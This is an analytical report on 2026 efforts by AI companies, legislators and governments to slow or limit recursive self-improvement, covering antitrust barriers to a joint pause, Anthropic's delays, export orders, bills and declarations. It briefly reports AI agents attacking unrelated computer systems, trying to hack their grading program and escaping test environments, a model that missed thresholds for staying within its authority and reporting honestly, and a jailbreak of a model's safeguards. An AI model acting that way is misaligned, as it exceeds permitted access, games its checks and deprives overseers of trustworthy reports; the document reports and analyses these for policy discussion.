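Companies that won the right to a full hearing might still lose. An association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general might not follow a lenient federal policy.

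The danger depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which has several versions. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with those capabilities and met agreed safety thresholds.

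| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have agreed nothing |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still halts another's work |
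| Formal agreement | The companies promise one another to pause | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |

A stronger commitment therefore carries more legal risk. Rivals trust a pause more if it includes notices, inspections and penalties, but a plaintiff could use the same features to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Felstead suggests two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which are already reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies about federal regulators, though not about private lawsuits. A better remedy would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead saw no sign in June that Congress was about to pass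 one. He opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies, which might use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

Any laboratory could have paused on its own after the 2023 letter, so antitrust law does not explain why they ignored it. The law matters more in 2026 because several companies have said that they want to slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of precautions a company takes by itself, but a joint pause would still carry legal risk.

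### September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September.

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. First, progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

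The response was very different from the one in 2023. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who quickly agreed. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

They endorsed Amodei's plan, which was less than a pause because it would let companies continue training models, provided they took enough time to make them safe. First, each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with office passes, company laptops and much the same access as employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman calls it a "great idea" and says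 OpenAI will do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third step was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the verification that Anthropic's June offer lacked. They would be well placed to notice a secret training run at their host company, but they could not reassure an American company about a Chinese laboratory that had not let them in.

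Amodei expected a speed limit on RSI to be among the hardest things for rival governments to agree on. He argued that if both sides slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", each would lose little strategic advantage and AI would be much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. The comparison works best if both sides slow down by the same amount. If one side cheats, even a modest difference in speed could become a large lead when each gain contributes to the next.

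Campaigners wanted more than this. In Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called making AI research fully autonomous "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Brakel, the institute's policy director, issued *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) on 28 September, after a group of heads of state had called for international control of advanced AI. The statement urged countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until researchers knew how to make it safe. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already asked for the same thing. Brakel also wanted governments to fund hardware for verifying a future agreement between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield AI companies from liability.

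The institute had addressed its 2023 letter mainly to laboratories, with governments as a fallback. By 2026 it had concluded that companies could not be trusted to police themselves, and it was asking governments to act first. It also now wanted to limit the process that builds a model instead of the model's size. That process is more directly related to the danger but harder to measure. Brakel's statement does not specify how much RSI a limit should allow.

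The following day, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

*你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that OpenAI did shelve one product that month, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had missed the company's thresholds for staying within its authority and for telling users clearly what it had done. Shelving it was a sacrifice for a company about to present its new products to developers. But OpenAI released a cheaper model, Sol, which performed almost as well as Astra on coding and computer use. Delaying a release also does not slow RSI if the company can still use the model in its own research.

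### Crossing a threshold

Anthropic's revised safety policy still has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met that threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current models do.

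No pause followed. Anthropic went public nine days later and raised $81 billion.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated his view that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the meantime, the company took three steps.

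- It postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no specific incident had prompted the delay.
- It began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports.
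- It introduced a 14-day wait after training each new frontier model, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable.

The postponement is substantial if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. Investors did not seem worried, since the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

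The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Neither period would slow research much at present, because a company can keep using its previous model while it waits. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, and the next model would be ready in 120 days without a wait. A 14-day wait would then delay the next model by about 2 days, and a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by 10 to 15 days.

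| Length of wait | Delay to the next model | Most rounds possible in a year, if each model helps build the next |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 4 |

The 14-day wait would matter more if AI shortened each round from months to days, because it would then set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Amodei defends the wait on similar grounds, saying that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor as soon as it is finished. With 26 rounds a year, however, people would have only two weeks to study each model before it started work on the next.

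OpenAI responded within hours. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) describes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on companies to set joint safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it exceeds human intelligence. Anthropic had instead proposed limiting the speed of development. Few people who replied to either announcement online were impressed. InfoQ's *“真希望谷歌把他们碾碎”* (2026) quotes one who thought both companies wanted the government's protection before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers and China.

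### Whether anyone has tried

The record since 2023 is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it first appears. No group of frontier developers has made a binding agreement to pause, so no such agreement has broken down. Signing a letter does not bind anyone to pause. The clearest case of a developer abandoning restraint is Anthropic's decision to drop its training commitment, which shows how hard it is for one company to hold back while its rivals continue.

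The failure to reach an agreement is still some evidence that restraint is difficult, because the fear that a rival will cheat can stop people from signing an agreement as well as make them leave one. But companies also had no way to check on one another and had legal reasons not to try. Embedded evaluators and a change in the law could reduce both problems, at least within the United States. If companies still refused to pause after that, or evaded a legally required pause, that would be much stronger evidence for premise 5.

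Better verification will not produce a pause unless the companies want one, and they may not. In June Anthropic wrote as if it would welcome a joint pause, but in November its chief executive called pausing undesirable, and he and his rivals have instead endorsed slower progress with more checks. An agreement drawn up by the companies would therefore probably set a speed limit or a fairly high cap, and would still let AI help build its successors. Stricter limits would have to come from governments.

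## Attempts by governments to limit self-improving AI

Governments can impose limits that developers would not agree to voluntarily. In June 2026 the US government had two of the world's most capable models taken out of service with a single letter. But no government has banned recursive self-improvement, and most of what governments have produced so far is draft laws and declarations, neither of which is binding.

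### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

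The order was not about RSI. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help people find flaws in software. The company replied that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It warned that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If Anthropic is right, the government already has a power that could stop new releases across the American industry.

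The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the basis was probably a 2018 export control law. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad.

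The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments.

A state can therefore stop a product quickly if one company runs it on its own servers and obeys the law. It could not have recalled an open-weight model, because people download those and run them on their own machines. The order also did not remove the ability that worried officials, if Anthropic is right that rival models had it too.

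Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping RSI because they restrict who may have a technology, not how its owner uses it within the country. As Anthropic described the order, its American staff could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 to work on the model's successor. A similar order might still slow a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers. To stop the research altogether, the government would need power over training and unreleased models.

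### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. The Commission can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

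The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But these duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and a company can use its best model to build the next one for months without selling it to anyone.

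The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Lawyers can therefore argue either way about whether the act covers a model that exists only inside a company.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may show whether EU law covers such testing. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes it, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

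If those lawyers are right, the exemption probably also covers RSI inside a company, since that is development before sale too. Even if the Commission wins, the exemption might still cover such RSI, because the ruling could depend on the harm the agents did to outsiders, and an RSI project that stayed inside its data centre would not yet have harmed anyone.

The Commission also has no direct way to stop research in an American data centre. It could threaten action against the models that a company sells in Europe, which might persuade the company to disclose more about its internal work. A fine would be less of a threat, because the maximum for a company with $40 billion in annual turnover would be $1.2 billion. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 11 days in the third quarter of 2026.

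### The Sanders and Casar bill

The strictest proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

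*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released earlier that month, set a lower threshold. It proposed banning any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that threshold.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could lengthen the pause by leaving posts vacant, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

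Like any fixed limit on training compute, the 10^25 threshold would lose force as algorithms improved.

The part of the bill most directly relevant to RSI would ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. This ban does not depend on counting operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of six listed traits, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive people, to help design weapons of mass destruction, and to modify its own functions.

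Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even for use inside a company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that people already use. In their press release, the sponsors describe today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the leading developers would violate the ban as soon as it took effect.

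The objection reads the bill's text correctly. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress would also make it hard to deny that Claude "greatly accelerates" research. A supporter could answer that the bill is meant to stop such systems, but Casar has said that it would not pause all AI. Because the bill prohibits a capacity regardless of use, the ban would apply to a model wherever it ran, including in a bank's coding assistant, which may run on the same model that a laboratory uses for its experiments.

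That choice would let inspectors test a finished model without having to find out what a company does with it. But developers may be unable to remove a model's skill at AI research without also removing much of the programming skill that customers pay for.

The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, a day after METR published its estimate. He said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. Its drafters would have to define RSI and decide whether to ban it in the inclusive sense or ban only full RSI.

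### Khanna's bill and two milder ones

*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves. The bill would also prohibit models from changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity.

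An ordinary coding assistant would probably be legal under this approach. Laboratories where AI proposes most of the experiments and a person approves them are harder to classify. If that approval is enough for an improvement to count as human-made, a company could automate nearly everything else. If it is not, the agency would have to license much of the work that leading developers already do.

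Khanna's plan would do more than the Sanders and Casar bill to help the government find out what a company is doing. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, whereas Amodei's embedded evaluators work at the company's invitation. The agency would license both training and deployment, and regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. Employees who disabled safeguards, activity logs or shutdown controls could face criminal charges. Khanna consulted METR, MIRI and other safety organisations on the bill, which he was still planning to introduce when he described it to CNBC in late September.

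Two bipartisan bills would not go as far. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to do this (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The government could use this emergency power against RSI, but officials would first need to know that a dangerous project was under way.

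The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI systems do AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides). Evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including how much work AI completes without human review. The bill would not limit recursive self-improvement, but any law that limited it based on AI's share of the work would need figures like these. The requests would be made under testing agreements between the government and the companies, so a developer without one might escape them.

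None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors who want to continue will have to reintroduce their bills. They will then need either the support of the president, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", or enough votes to override a veto.

### Two international declarations

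The leaders of Norway and Finland began a wider effort on 21 September 2026 with a one-page statement, which appears in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and made three requests.

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
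- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, signed the call at launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

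The statement does not mention recursive self-improvement. Its first request is for testing before deployment, but a company could comply and still use an untested model for its own research. The third request comes closest, because an institution that convened states when AI reached certain capability thresholds could include automated AI research among them. However, the signatories asked states only to explore the idea.

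At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for international safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that fears of losing control were "not a reason to pause its further development" and opposed any new structure for global governance, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technology cliques and urged countries to promote open-source models. Such models would make recursive self-improvement harder to limit, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Britain plans to make control of AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027.

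France gathered a second group in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. By then, three of the large powers missing in September had joined one of the two declarations, but the United States, China and India had joined neither.

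Companies signed the Paris declaration too, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and xAI are not on either list. The developers promised to set up ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This promise is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than anything in the September call, because it covers models that the public never sees.

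Companies that sign the declaration promise to have a shutdown mechanism, but it does not say when they must use it and sets no penalty for never building one. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

Signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The strength of this promise depends on the authority. The governments of Finland and Sierra Leone can sign a declaration on frontier AI, but the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are based, did not sign.

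### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than either declaration, because most leading developers are in those two countries. Their presidents met twice in the autumn of 2026. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

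The second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced larger claims with less evidence to support them. Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

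None of this mentions RSI. The phrase "always under human control" has no agreed meaning. It could be read as ruling out full RSI, in which no person takes part, but a laboratory could claim to satisfy it by having somebody approve each new model or by keeping the ability to shut the system down.

The incident channel is the more practical result. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation could stop China from treating it as a deliberate attack. But neither side can use the channel to check whether the other is automating its research. Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would begin to address that problem, but neither government has announced such an agreement.

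Some analysts think the two countries should concentrate on agreements like the incident channel. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the researcher Muhammad Amir argues that a pause requires trust that Washington and Beijing lack. He prefers measures that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as requiring human authorisation for lethal force and setting up direct lines for use in a crisis.

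His case for crisis channels is persuasive, but his case against a pause is weaker. He claims that a freeze "fails the moment one suspects defection", but in an assurance game, a state can have some suspicion and still do better by holding back, as long as it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. His main evidence is that China produced advanced chips despite American export controls. This shows how hard it is to hold back a rival who wants to advance, but it is little evidence about an agreement in which both sides stop and let each other verify it. His alternatives also would not limit RSI, since a country could follow all of them while fully automating its AI research.

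### Which measures would bind a developer tomorrow

Suppose an American company has just finished its strongest model and plans to let it design and train a successor tomorrow, in the company's own data centre and with no release scheduled.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would require of this company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Risk assessment and incident reports for models sold in Europe; disputed for an internal model |
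| US export controls | Binding | On the June pattern, cutting off foreign nationals if the government sends a letter |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill | Nothing now; if enacted, stopping the project |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Proposed bill | Nothing now; if enacted, getting an agency's approval first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed bill | Nothing now; if enacted, shutting the model down when ordered |
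| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Bill | Nothing now; if enacted, possible requests for figures on automated research |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Declaration | Nothing |
| Paris declaration | Declaration | If the company signed, keeping its promise to have a way of shutting the model down |
| US–China statements | Political statements | Nothing |

None of these measures would require the company to get permission. The two binding ones could still affect it, but the Commission would first have to show that the research exemption did not apply, and the Commerce Department would need a reason to act.

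Either authority would also have to learn about the project in time. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but under the company's current rule a new model can start work on its successor after only 14 days. Anthropic chose that rule and can change it without asking any government.
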